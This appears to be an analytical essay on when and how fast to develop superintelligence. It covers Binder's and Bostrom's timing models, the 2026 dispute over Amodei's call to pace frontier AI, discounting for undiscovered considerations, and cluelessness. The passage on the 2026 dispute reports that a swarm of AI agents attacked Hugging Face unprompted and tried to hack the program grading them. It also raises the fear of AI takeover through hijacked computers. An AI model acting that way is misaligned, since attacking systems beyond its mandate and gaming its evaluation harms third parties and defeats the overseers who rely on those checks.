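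In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the safety gained by delaying a launch against the risk of extinction from other causes during the delay. Waiting another year is worthwhile if safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than other dangers lower the chance of surviving that year. Suppose a launch today has a 50% risk of extinction, and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the launch risk has fallen below 1%. If they carry a 1% risk, the best time is after about 17 years, when the launch risk is still almost 9%.

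With these figures, an immediate launch would be best only if other dangers carried more than about a 10% chance of extinction per year. Lesser dangers shorten the ideal delay but don't eliminate it. If the launch risk is already low, much smaller dangers are enough to justify launching immediately. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

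Binder also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should. For example, a ruler might plan to launch superintelligence as soon as the risk is below 20%, and be holding back because it is 30%. A new safety technique that halves the risk to 15% would prompt the ruler to launch, even though humanity would do better to wait for safer methods. Sharing safety techniques can therefore increase the total risk if a dangerous actor was holding back only out of fear.

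### Counting only people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might have lived if superintelligence had arrived sooner and produced better medicine. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On the *impersonal* view, which counts all the people who might ever live, a few years' delay matters little if it lowers the risk of extinction. Delay is harder to justify on the *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, because many of them will die in the meantime.

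Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He supposes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching now increases life expectancy when

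$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is the break-even point for average life expectancy, and Bostrom does not recommend accepting such a risk. He observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. Discounting future years by 3% a year lowers the break-even risk to roughly 44%, because 1,400 years of expected life are then worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also tabulates the case of a 50% risk that research cannot reduce. In that case, launching at once is best without discounting, and never launching is best with it. If life after launch would be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best even with discounting.

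When research can reduce the risk, the question is how long to wait. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the rate at which research lowers it, and let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Without discounting, the best delay in years is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. The same starting risk and rate of progress gave 38 years in the calculation for the whole of humanity's future. Nothing about AI differs between the two calculations. In one, waiting a year costs 2.5% of the people whose lives count, and in the other it costs a 0.1% chance of losing the future.

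The person-affecting view favours speed only relative to the impersonal view. It supports a delay of years when the risk is high and research is reducing it. It supports an immediate launch when the risk is low, or when research is so slow that most people would die waiting. The best launch date also differs from person to person, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour a somewhat earlier launch.

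In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and the slogan as a general case for acceleration, then retreat to the narrow calculation when challenged. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and so deserved study. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means nobody can cite the paper as Bostrom's overall verdict on timing, especially as he left the impersonal analysis for later work.

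### The dispute over pace in 2026

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

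In the essay, he describes his goal in the words of an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and explains that this does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Anthropic immediately committed to one of the three steps, giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. The other two, common limits among companies in democratic countries and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, need the cooperation of others.

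*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it is possible to build it safely. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, "we would stop".

Some opponents reject the claim about safety and want to go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes that careful engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, so they disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative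 Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

The two governments whose agreement matters most responded with hostility, though for opposite reasons. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China condemned the plan as a "Cold War playbook". China had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants to slow down without letting China take the lead. He combines the plan with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions protect the lead that lets American companies slow down, but they also give China a reason to treat the slowdown as part of the competition. Whether they help therefore depends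 partly on whether an agreement with China was ever possible.

Another group of objections concerns who would control the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race for market share and investment is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and questions whether the industry should police itself. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, distrusts the regulator instead. He objects that Amodei has no plan for aligning the officials who could shut AI down, and that costly rules would favour established companies. Someone could accept either objection and still want to slow development by other means. A commercial motive is a reason to discount those of Amodei's claims that only insiders can check, but it does not make his claims false.

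Even supporters of a slowdown may mean different things by it. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace. But Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model reduces misuse by customers but does little about AI that speeds up its own development, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei's waiting period targets that internal use.

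### If superintelligence cannot be aligned

The dispute between Amodei and those who want a ban also arises over MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which argues that society should prepare for many challenges besides AI takeover. Some readers objected that most of this preparation is useless unless people can align superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible. If people can't align it, they argued, building it would normally lead to takeover, humans would not be around to settle the other questions, and the only sensible plan is an enforced worldwide moratorium.

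Moorhouse agreed that someone who thinks takeover overwhelmingly likely should concentrate on preventing it, if necessary by preventing superintelligence. But he argued that how much effort a problem deserves depends on how likely failure is and how much the effort would help, as well as on whether failure would ruin everything else. A car crash on the way to the ceremony would ruin a wedding, but nobody spends the whole wedding budget on car safety. The reply was that crashes are rare, and that a better comparison would be a wedding where half of the engineers on the guest list expect the groom's upcoming space mission to kill him.

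Moorhouse also compared someone who puts the probability of takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. If preventing takeover and working on other challenges are equally neglected and equally likely to help, the first person should consider preventing takeover 60 times as important as the second does. But the other challenges still matter if there is no takeover, which the first person thinks is 40% likely and the second 99% likely, so the first should consider them about 0.4 times as important as the second does. Even someone who puts the probability of takeover at 90% should consider them about a tenth as important as the second person does.

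This is a good answer to the claim that takeover is very likely. It works less well against the claim that alignment is impossible, because then we could avoid takeover only by not building superintelligence, and we would have little need to prepare for life alongside it. The other work would keep its value only where it addresses risks from AI well short of superintelligence, such as helping a small group seize power or design weapons.

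The choice between alignment research and a moratorium depends on the probability that alignment is possible at all. Suppose a given sum spent on alignment research would raise the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points if alignment is possible and by nothing otherwise, while the same sum spent on a campaign for a moratorium would raise it by 4 points either way. Research is the better use of the money if the probability that alignment is possible exceeds 40%, and the campaign is better if it is below 40%. Amodei's promise to stop if he came to think safe AI impossible also implies a threshold, though he does not say what it is.

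Moorhouse does not claim to know that alignment will succeed. Engineers can build a safe bridge from parts that sometimes fail because they know the failure rates and add spare capacity. He thinks developers could do the same with AI if they could estimate its failure rates confidently, but he has no informed view on whether they will be able to. He also does not rule out a pause. He would rather a well-prepared society kept making discoveries than stopped indefinitely, but he would prefer stopping to a badly prepared society making many discoveries at once.

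### What would settle these disagreements

People can investigate some of the premises before they have to decide. Researchers can test whether methods that make one generation of models safer still work on the next, more capable one, which would help show whether delay is useful yet. Comparing models from different companies and countries gives a rough estimate of how far ahead the leader is, although unreleased models make it uncertain. Governments can test ways to verify that a data centre is idle before they sign a treaty that relies on them.

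Anthropic's slowdown will provide some evidence about whether companies use extra time well. Diario TI reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. This is evidence of effort, but the number of fixes does not measure how much the risk of catastrophe has fallen.

Some evidence would arrive only after the decision. Someone would have to build superintelligence to observe whether it removes the danger of engineered pandemics, or impose a moratorium to observe whether it becomes permanent. Repeated failures to align weaker systems could give good reason to stop, but success would leave open whether the same methods work on an AI that can outwit its testers. Conclusive proof that they do might come only once it was too late to withdraw the system.

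Whether to count future generations, how far to discount later years and how much priority to give the worst off are moral questions that no experiment will settle, but the answers do not always affect the next decision. Suppose the risk of launching today is 50% and research could halve it every year. The best delay is 3.9 years in the person-affecting calculation and about eight in the impersonal one, which puts other dangers at 0.1% a year. People who disagree about future generations could still support the extra year or two that Amodei wants, provided they agreed on the size of the risk and how fast research would reduce it.

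## How undiscovered considerations should change what we do

There may be arguments for and against slowing AI that nobody has found yet. Bostrom points out that someone discovers a new crucial consideration every once in a while, which suggests that more remain. Planners can't answer undiscovered arguments, but they can estimate how likely it is that such arguments exist and work out how that should affect the value of the current plan.

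### The argument from track record

Bostrom's slides include the phrase "pessimistic metainduction". In the philosophy of science, this is the argument that scientists have abandoned most of the theories that once seemed successful, and so will probably abandon today's as well. The same reasoning applies to strategy, because thoughtful people have made plans that a later consideration overturned without warning. We have no warning either, so our plans are probably no safer than theirs were.

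This argument needs more evidence of past reversals than we have. The nanotechnology ladder changes direction six times, but these are steps in a chain of reasoning, not occasions when someone changed what they were doing. The slides also list areas where crucial considerations may remain, such as the possibility that we live in a computer simulation, the existence of aliens, and information hazards (true information that does harm when it spreads), but these are guesses about where reversals might come from. GiveWell did change its mind about global catastrophic risks, but a few such cases are not enough to estimate how often reversals happen.

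To estimate how often serious new arguments reverse a plan, one also has to count the arguments that changed nothing. Suppose people remember two that reversed a plan. If they examined four serious new arguments in total, half were crucial, but if they examined 40, only one in 20 was. People tend to forget the arguments that left a plan unchanged, which makes reversals seem more common than they are.

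A fairer test would start from verdicts recorded in advance, such as those in Bostrom's 2014 slides. He considered whether we should want more of twelve things and tentatively answered yes or no for ten. He wanted more international cooperation and slower progress in computer hardware and AI, and put a question mark beside economic growth. If new arguments had reversed two of the ten verdicts by 2026, that would suggest a 20% chance of reversal per verdict over twelve years. This test would still require judgement, because his 2026 advice to approach AGI swiftly looks like a reversal, but he does not offer it as his overall view.

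We could in principle estimate how many crucial considerations are left from the rate at which researchers discover them. Suppose researchers put the same effort into each of three successive decades and find eight considerations, then four, then two. Each decade's work seems to find half of what remained, so about two are left. If they instead find four every decade, there is no sign that they are running out, and any number could remain. But effort rarely stays the same. If the number of researchers doubles every decade and they still find four, each researcher is finding half as many as before. New methods can also find considerations that the old ones never would have, and AI that reasons well about strategy would be such a method.

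Known gaps in our understanding provide better evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse count consciousness and infinite ethics among the subjects we do not fully understand. Their imagined planner of 1925 lacked most of game theory, population ethics and the theory of computation, and so could not have stated most of today's arguments about AI strategy. These gaps are good reason to think that important considerations remain undiscovered, but they do not establish how likely those considerations are to reverse any particular plan. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could justify a probability for this, so the figures that follow are only illustrative.

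### From a probability to a discount

Suppose a plan looks worth *v*, and there is a probability *q* that some consideration we have missed makes it equally harmful instead. Its expected value is

$$(1-q)v + q(-v) = (1-2q)v$$

With *v* = 10 and *q* = 0.3, the plan is worth 7 − 3 = 4. A 30% chance of being wrong therefore removes 60% of the value, because a wrong plan does harm in addition to losing the expected benefit.

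Several missed considerations could each reverse the plan, and a second reversal would restore the original direction. If there are *n* of them, each independently reversing the plan with probability *q*, the expected value is

$$(1-2q)^n\,v$$

With three considerations, the example plan is worth 0.4³ × 10 = 0.64. It still points the right way if none of them reverses it or exactly two do, and the chance of that is only 53%. The table gives the value of a plan that looks worth 10.

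| Chance that each consideration reverses the plan | One consideration | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.64 | 0.001 |
| 45% | 1 | 0.01 | almost 0 |

As long as *q* is below one half, the value approaches zero but never becomes negative. If *q* were above one half, the formula would imply that we should do the opposite. But general doubt about our reasoning can't justify that, because the opposite plan could just as easily be undermined by considerations we have missed.

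The formula also assumes that a reversal exactly mirrors the expected benefit. If a reversal would do 30 units of harm, the plan is worth 7 − 9 = −2, and we should drop it even though it will probably succeed. If the missed consideration makes the plan useless rather than harmful, the plan is still worth 7. Unknown considerations can also be favourable. With a 30% chance of reversal and another 30% chance that the plan is twice as good as it looks, the expected value is 4 + 6 − 3 = 7. Applying the full discount assumes that surprises are mostly bad, which is plausible for a plan chosen because it looked unusually good, but not for every plan.

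### When the discount changes a decision

Discounting every option by the same proportion for undiscovered considerations doesn't change their ranking. If plan A looks worth 10 and plan B looks worth 6, a 30% chance that such a consideration would turn each plan's benefit into an equal harm reduces their expected values to 4 and 2.4, which is no reason to switch from A to B. It might still be a reason to do neither, because A may use up resources whether or not it brings the expected benefits. If those resources are worth 5, A is worthwhile at 10 but not at 4.

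Unequal discounts can change the ranking. If B has only a 10% chance of reversal, it is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which is more than A's 4. So planners need to judge which plans are more exposed to missed considerations. A missed consideration could reverse a plan in more ways if the plan depends on how governments will react to a pause, and then on how the pause will affect a race, than if it fixes a known security flaw.

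This helps answer an objection to Bostrom's advice, in the last chapter of his book, to prefer projects that are good across many scenarios and moral views. A commenter on *Superintelligence 29* suspected that this was mere ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that can lead people to turn down good bets. The commenter allowed that the advice would make sense if people tend to overestimate the benefits of their projects. Unequal discounts are another reason to follow it. Even someone who cares only about expected value should choose B over A, because B is less likely to backfire.

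### The optimizer's curse and discounting twice

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the plan with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if their estimates are unbiased. Every estimate contains some error, and a plan is more likely to rank first if the error is in its favour.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who chooses that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks when one option is much better than the others. In a later correction to their figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) found that if the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option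 73% of the time. If the values are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is only 0.07. The disappointment grows with the number of options, reaching about two standard deviations with 30 equally good ones, according to a textbook quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

A commenter there shows how the curse can also lead to a bad choice. Each of ten boxes has a label estimating how many gold coins it holds. One label is accurate and reads 50. The other nine are very unreliable, and the highest of them reads 60. Those nine boxes all hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds.

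Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a judgement of what such options are usually worth, before choosing. The less reliable the estimate, the closer it moves to the prior. Suppose plans of a certain kind are worth 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Plan A's estimate of 10 has an error of 4, and plan B's estimate of 6 has an error of 1. When the values and errors are normally distributed, the weight on an estimate is the variance of the plans' true values divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance:

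$$\text{A: } 2 + \tfrac{4}{4+16}(10-2) = 3.6 \qquad \text{B: } 2 + \tfrac{4}{4+1}(6-2) = 5.2$$

B is the better choice, although A had much the higher estimate.

If the prior is sound, the adjusted figures do not have the same problem as the original estimates, a possibility another commenter raises. The original estimates are unbiased in the sense that if many plans are truly worth 4, their estimates average 4. But a planner knows only the estimate, and so needs to know what plans with an estimate of 10, for example, are worth on average. The adjusted figure is that average, so choosing the plan with the highest adjusted figure produces no expected disappointment and requires no further adjustment.

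For the same reason, a planner should not discount twice for undiscovered considerations. If a planner has already reduced a plan's value from 10 to 4 because of a 30% chance of reversal, reducing it again to 1.6 counts the same risk twice. This mistake is easy to make when the first discount is implicit in the prior. A prior based on how well past plans turned out already includes the harm from considerations that the people who made them missed, so the planner should not also multiply by 1 − 2*q*. That harm is not included if the prior is based on how well past plans were *expected* to turn out.

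Priors are much easier to find in some fields than in others. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tests such an adjustment at Meta Platforms and reports that it reduced bias better than existing methods. For an intelligence explosion, there are no past cases from which to estimate a prior. GiveWell, in a passage quoted in *The best cause will disappoint you*, argues that rough estimates need this sort of adjustment but that one can rarely make it reasonably with an explicit formula. Planners of long-range AI strategy therefore have good reason to shrink their estimates but little basis for deciding by how much.

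### The value of finding out first

A planner can look for the missing consideration before acting, instead of discounting the plan and going ahead. If the plan looks worth 10 but has a 30% chance of being worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0, then acting now has an expected value of 4. A planner who learned the truth first would go ahead in the 70% of cases where the plan is good and cancel it in the rest, for an expected value of 7. The search is therefore worth up to 3, minus any loss from delay. If delay reduces the plan's benefit by a tenth, searching first is worth 6.3, which still beats acting now. Acting at once is better only if delay destroys more than about 43% of the benefit.

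If the discovery also revealed that the opposite plan was worth 10, the planner would gain 10 either way, and the search would be worth up to 6. Information has this kind of value only when it could change the decision, so a planner who would cancel or go ahead regardless of what the search found should not spend resources on it.

If the search finds an existing flaw only half the time, it is worth 1.5 instead of 3. It may also raise false alarms, since people can make persuasive arguments for false conclusions. Suppose that when the plan is sound, there is a 20% chance that the search produces a convincing but mistaken objection. Cancelling a good plan for that reason loses 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.4 on average. The search is then worth only 0.1, so checking arguments can matter as much as finding them.

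### When to stop searching

Each search that finds nothing is some evidence that there is nothing to find. If a plan has a 30% chance of being flawed and each round of searching has a 50% chance of catching a flaw, one unsuccessful round lowers the probability of a flaw to about 18%, and a second lowers it to about 10%. The expected value of searching falls too, from 1.5 for the first round to 0.88 for the second and 0.48 for the third. If each round uses resources worth 1 unit, the planner should search once and, if that finds nothing, act, accepting a risk of almost one in five that the plan is harmful.

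This rule ends investigation too early when several considerations have to be settled before any of them is useful. Suppose there are three possible reversals, each with a 30% chance of being real, that the planner can investigate one at a time. Acting without any investigation is worth 0.64. Settling one reversal raises that to 1.12, settling two to 2.32, and settling all three to 5.32. If each investigation uses up 1 unit of value, the first isn't worth doing on its own, but all three together are.

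The calculation assumes that the planner knows there are three possible reversals. On a deliberation ladder, nobody knows how many steps remain, so waiting until we are sure could mean waiting forever. A planner can still set a limit in advance by asking when the plan will lose its value, how much of that time a search would take, and which discoveries would change the choice. If AI capabilities are doubling every few months, the deadline may come long before the searches stop being useful. The planner then has to act on a figure like 4, even though a better-informed choice would have been worth more.

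### Bostrom's six responses

Bostrom ends his talk by saying he has no crisp answer to the problem, and suggests six things one might "do a little bit of". They work in different circumstances, and several can fail badly.

He advises against acting hastily, especially in ways that cannot be undone. Reversible plans call for less caution because trying one is often the quickest way to learn. Suppose a planner could start the example plan at once, discover within a year whether it is harmful, and undo it at a total loss of 1. Starting would be worth 7 − 0.3 = 6.7, almost as much as knowing the truth from the start, so even a short delay would be a mistake. Caution also backfires when waiting permanently removes an option. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might agree now to share the benefits of superintelligence, since neither knows who will build it first and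 the winner will have no incentive to sign afterwards.

Bostrom also recommends investing in analysis, both to find crucial considerations and to assemble them from their components. According to the calculations above, this is worthwhile only if the search has a fair chance of succeeding before the deadline and someone can tell a real discovery from a false alarm. Bostrom acknowledges that he does this kind of work himself, so he may be biased in its favor.

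When a new argument seems to change a plan's value enormously, Bostrom advises changing one's estimate by less than the argument suggests. His slides compare this to *quiescence search*, a technique from computer chess. A program that stops calculating just after it captures a queen may rate its position as winning when its opponent is about to capture a queen in return. With quiescence search, the program keeps calculating until the exchanges are over. A planner should likewise work through the obvious replies to a new argument before acting on it.

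Suppose a new argument implies that an existing plan is worth −10, and that winding the plan up would lose 5. At face value, the planner should stop. But if there is a 30% chance that another consideration will reverse the new argument and make the plan worth +10, continuing has an expected value of −4, so it is better to carry on for now. If stopping lost nothing, the planner should still stop, because −4 is worse than 0. The planner also has to allow for the chance that undiscovered considerations will reverse the arguments behind the existing plan.

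Bostrom suggests the *parliamentary model* for doubts about ethics rather than facts. Someone unsure which moral theory is true imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates debate and bargain, and the person does what they decide. For example, one theory's party might hold 60% of the seats and another's 40%, and the two might disagree about both AI safety rules and animal farming. The larger party values getting its way at 10 on AI and 1 on farming, and the smaller party has the opposite priorities. Under majority rule, the larger party would win both votes and never need to compromise. But if a lottery weighted by seats settled each vote, the larger party could expect 6.6 and the smaller 4.4. Both would then gain by trading votes, since each could get its way on the issue it cares about most and receive 10.

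The parliamentary model keeps a planner from relying entirely on one theory, and Bostrom considers it unlikely to recommend anything totally crazy. It is less helpful when the delegates have nothing to trade, such as when they disagree only about when to launch superintelligence. A theory that nobody has thought of has no delegates. And if the missing consideration is a fact, such as how a rival would respond to a pause, every delegate may be relying on the same mistaken assumption.

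Bostrom also suggests giving more weight to near-term and convenient aims. Someone with both egoistic and altruistic aims, whose altruistic plans keep reversing, might act on the egoistic aims until the altruistic plans stabilize. In the example, a near-term project reliably worth 3 is worse than the long-range plan when the plan faces one possible reversal (worth 4), but much better when it faces three (worth 0.64).

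Large stakes can defeat this reasoning. If the long-range plan looks worth 1,000 instead of 10, it is still worth 64 after accounting for three possible reversals. The near-term project may also have long-range effects, as the secretary's mailing list did by helping computer scientists work faster. Someone who gives those effects full weight still faces the problem, even with a project that produces quick results. The advice suits people who care about the near-term aim for its own sake but gives others little reason to change.

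Finally, Bostrom would develop civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, with more emphasis on using powers well than on gaining new ones. According to *Superintelligence 29*, the last chapter of his book similarly recommends assembling capable supporters, including well-informed donors, and shaping the field's culture so that people can respond when a new crucial consideration appears. The advantage is that nobody has to guess what the consideration will be. If better institutions raised the chance of catching a flaw from 20% to 50%, they would add 0.9 to the value of each decision like the one in the example, or 9 over ten such decisions.

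Building capacity takes time, so it may come too late for an early intelligence explosion. It can also give better forecasts and strategy to a group that wants to seize power. Bostrom's emphasis on how people use their powers is meant to avoid this, but it is easier to teach people to forecast than to make them use the forecasts well. He calls building capacity a reasonable guess and accepts that a crucial consideration could show it to be wrong.

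### When institutions ignore a discovery

All of these calculations assume that people act on what they learn. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to uncover radical new truths, some of which may warrant rethinking plans substantially. They compare the possible disruption to that caused by heliocentrism and the theory of evolution, but think the greater danger may be that society doesn't take such ideas seriously enough. Institutions may be slow to change, and people who benefit from the old methods may resist. If a search is worth 3 when a decision-maker acts on the result, but there is only a one-in-five chance of that happening, the search is worth 0.6.

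Even a useful finding that threatens nobody can go unread. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Andrew Gelman recalls that he and his co-authors published an analysis much like Smith and Winkler's a year after theirs, and that other researchers have cited it three times in 20 years. He suspects its dull title was part of the reason.

Governments face further obstacles. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials already choose advisers partly for their loyalty and ideology, even though they could choose impartial experts. Officials may likewise follow only the AI advice that appeals to them. In 2025, when the two were writing, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas also could not easily use the most powerful public models. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing such restrictions and training staff before the most important decisions have to be made.

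Some resistance to AI advice is reasonable, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to become better than people at arguing for arbitrary conclusions, and someone who cannot tell its good arguments from its bad ones is right to be wary of both. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for a couple of months. This is encouraging because the theories were false, but with a new consideration, nobody would know in advance which way the AI should move people.

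MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI systems can earn trust on questions people can check, such as forecasts and mathematics, and that this trust will carry over to harder questions. A good forecasting record is useful evidence that an adviser is reliable, but it is weaker evidence that the adviser is reliable on ethics or a unique strategic choice, where no result will arrive in time to check the advice.

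Institutions can also commit to a response before a discovery makes anyone defensive. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on a trigger that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, because a series of small advances might never alarm anyone. A government could similarly write down which findings would make it change its AI strategy. It could also give a named official the power to reopen the plan when a consideration nobody had imagined appears, and set a deadline for a public reply.

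## The argument that we cannot compare long-range actions

A planner who wants to discount a plan for considerations nobody has found needs a probability, such as a 30% chance that the plan will do harm. Some philosophers argue that we have no adequate grounds for any such probability when a plan's effects reach into the far future. They conclude that we cannot tell which of two actions has the better total consequences, a condition they call *cluelessness*. If they are right, an impartial altruist has no more reason to support slower AI development than to oppose it.

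### From a bandit's mercy to maximal cluelessness

James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) argues against the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who raids a village and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Judged by total consequences, the bandit apparently should have killed her, though he could not have known it. Lenman thinks a great many actions are like this. Saving or killing someone changes who is born later, and those people affect others in turn, so the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

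In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves replied that such cases are less troubling than they look. For all the bandit knew, sparing the woman was as likely to prevent a tyrant as to produce one. The two possibilities cancel out in expectation, so he could reasonably base his decision on the effects he could foresee. Greaves calls cases like this *simple cluelessness*.

She is more worried about *complex cluelessness*, where we have some reason to think that an action's unforeseeable effects will tend to be better than the alternative's, some reason to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. For example, a donation that prevents malaria also affects population and economic growth, and there are serious arguments both that these later effects are good and that they are bad. The arguments about slowing AI are similar. Extra time for safety research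 is a systematic reason to delay, the risk of helping a careless developer is a systematic reason not to, and the two may not balance.

In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), Andreas Mogensen goes further and argues that our probabilities for distant effects should be so imprecise that we cannot say whether it is better to give to the Against Malaria Foundation or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. People who try to do the most good per dollar usually consider the malaria charity far better.

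### A rule that requires every probability to agree

*Imprecise probabilities* are sets or ranges of probabilities, used when the evidence does not support a single number. In the earlier example, the expected value of delaying AI was 25*p* − 15, where *p* is the probability that people use the extra time well. Suppose the evidence shows that *p* is between 0.4 and 0.8 but gives no reason to prefer any value in that range. The expected value of delay then ranges from −5 to +5.

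Mogensen uses the *maximality rule*, which allows us to prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value on every admissible probability. Delay is better than doing nothing if *p* is 0.8 and worse if *p* is 0.4, so the rule doesn't allow us to prefer either. The two options are *incomparable*, not equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus for choosing delay would make delay better, but a bonus of 1 only moves the range of expected values to between −4 and +6, which still includes gains and losses.

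The rule can still rank some options. It ranks delay with the bonus above delay without it, even though the two ranges overlap, because the bonus adds 1 whatever *p* is. It would also rank delay above doing nothing if new evidence showed that *p* was at least 0.65, since delay would then be worth at least 1.25. So imprecision makes us clueless only if the ranges are wide enough to include both positive and negative values, which they may be for long-range plans. For example, if a plan looks worth 10 but its chance of reversal could be anywhere between 30% and 60%, its value after discounting ranges from 4 to −2.

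### What unawareness adds

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the ranges are that wide, in a four-post sequence that includes *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025). His main reason is *unawareness*, which means that our actions have many possible outcomes we have not thought of and others we have thought of only coarsely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers a future in which the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips, another in which it leaves humans 1% of the resources, and many others that nobody has described.

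Ordinary expected value requires outcomes that we can weigh against each other. Suppose plan B saves two more lives than plan A in one situation, while A saves one more than B in another situation that is three times as likely. A is better, because three times one is more than two. We may not know which situation will arise, but we know what we are trading off. Greaves and William MacAskill think that unawareness is no different in principle, because in both cases we lack information and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), a restatement that shares its title with Greaves's article, answers that under unawareness we cannot specify the outcomes we would be trading off. He accepts that we could make up a number for the value of "misaligned AI takes over", but objects that nothing would favour that number over many others.

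He replaces expected value with *unawareness-inclusive expected value*, or UEV, which one calculates in four steps:

1. List the broad outcomes one is aware of, and add a *catch-all* for every possibility they leave out.
2. Describe several more specific versions of each outcome, as rough stand-ins for the real possibilities.
3. Give each version a value, and collect all the probability distributions over the versions that are consistent with one's evidence and principles.
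4. Work out the action's expected value under each distribution, and keep the whole set of answers.

If *v*(*w*) is the value of a specific version *w*, and *P* is the set of admissible distributions, the UEV of a strategy *s* is

$$\text{UEV}(s) = \Big\{ \sum_w p(w \mid s)\,v(w) \;:\; p \in P \Big\}$$

Suppose the paperclip future is worth 0 and the future that leaves humans 1% of the resources is worth 1. If one admissible distribution gives the first future a probability of 80% and the second 20%, and another swaps these probabilities, the UEV includes both 0.2 and 0.8. DiGiovanni then applies the maximality rule. He concedes that the values in step 3 are also arbitrary, and defends the model only as the least bad way to represent a vague state of mind.

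### The argument premise by premise

The 2026 restatement has three premises. The first refers to an idealised version of ourselves who has the same evidence as we do but can add up all the possible consequences of an action.

1. *The normative premise.* To justify preferring A to B on impartial grounds, we must have reason to expect that our idealised self would give A the higher expected value. It is not enough that a rule of thumb favours A.
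2. *The conceptual premise.* If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting our idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. We should then neither assign the actions precise expected values nor force ourselves to make a best guess without numbers.
3. *The empirical premise.* Our understanding of any two actions' consequences really is that coarse.

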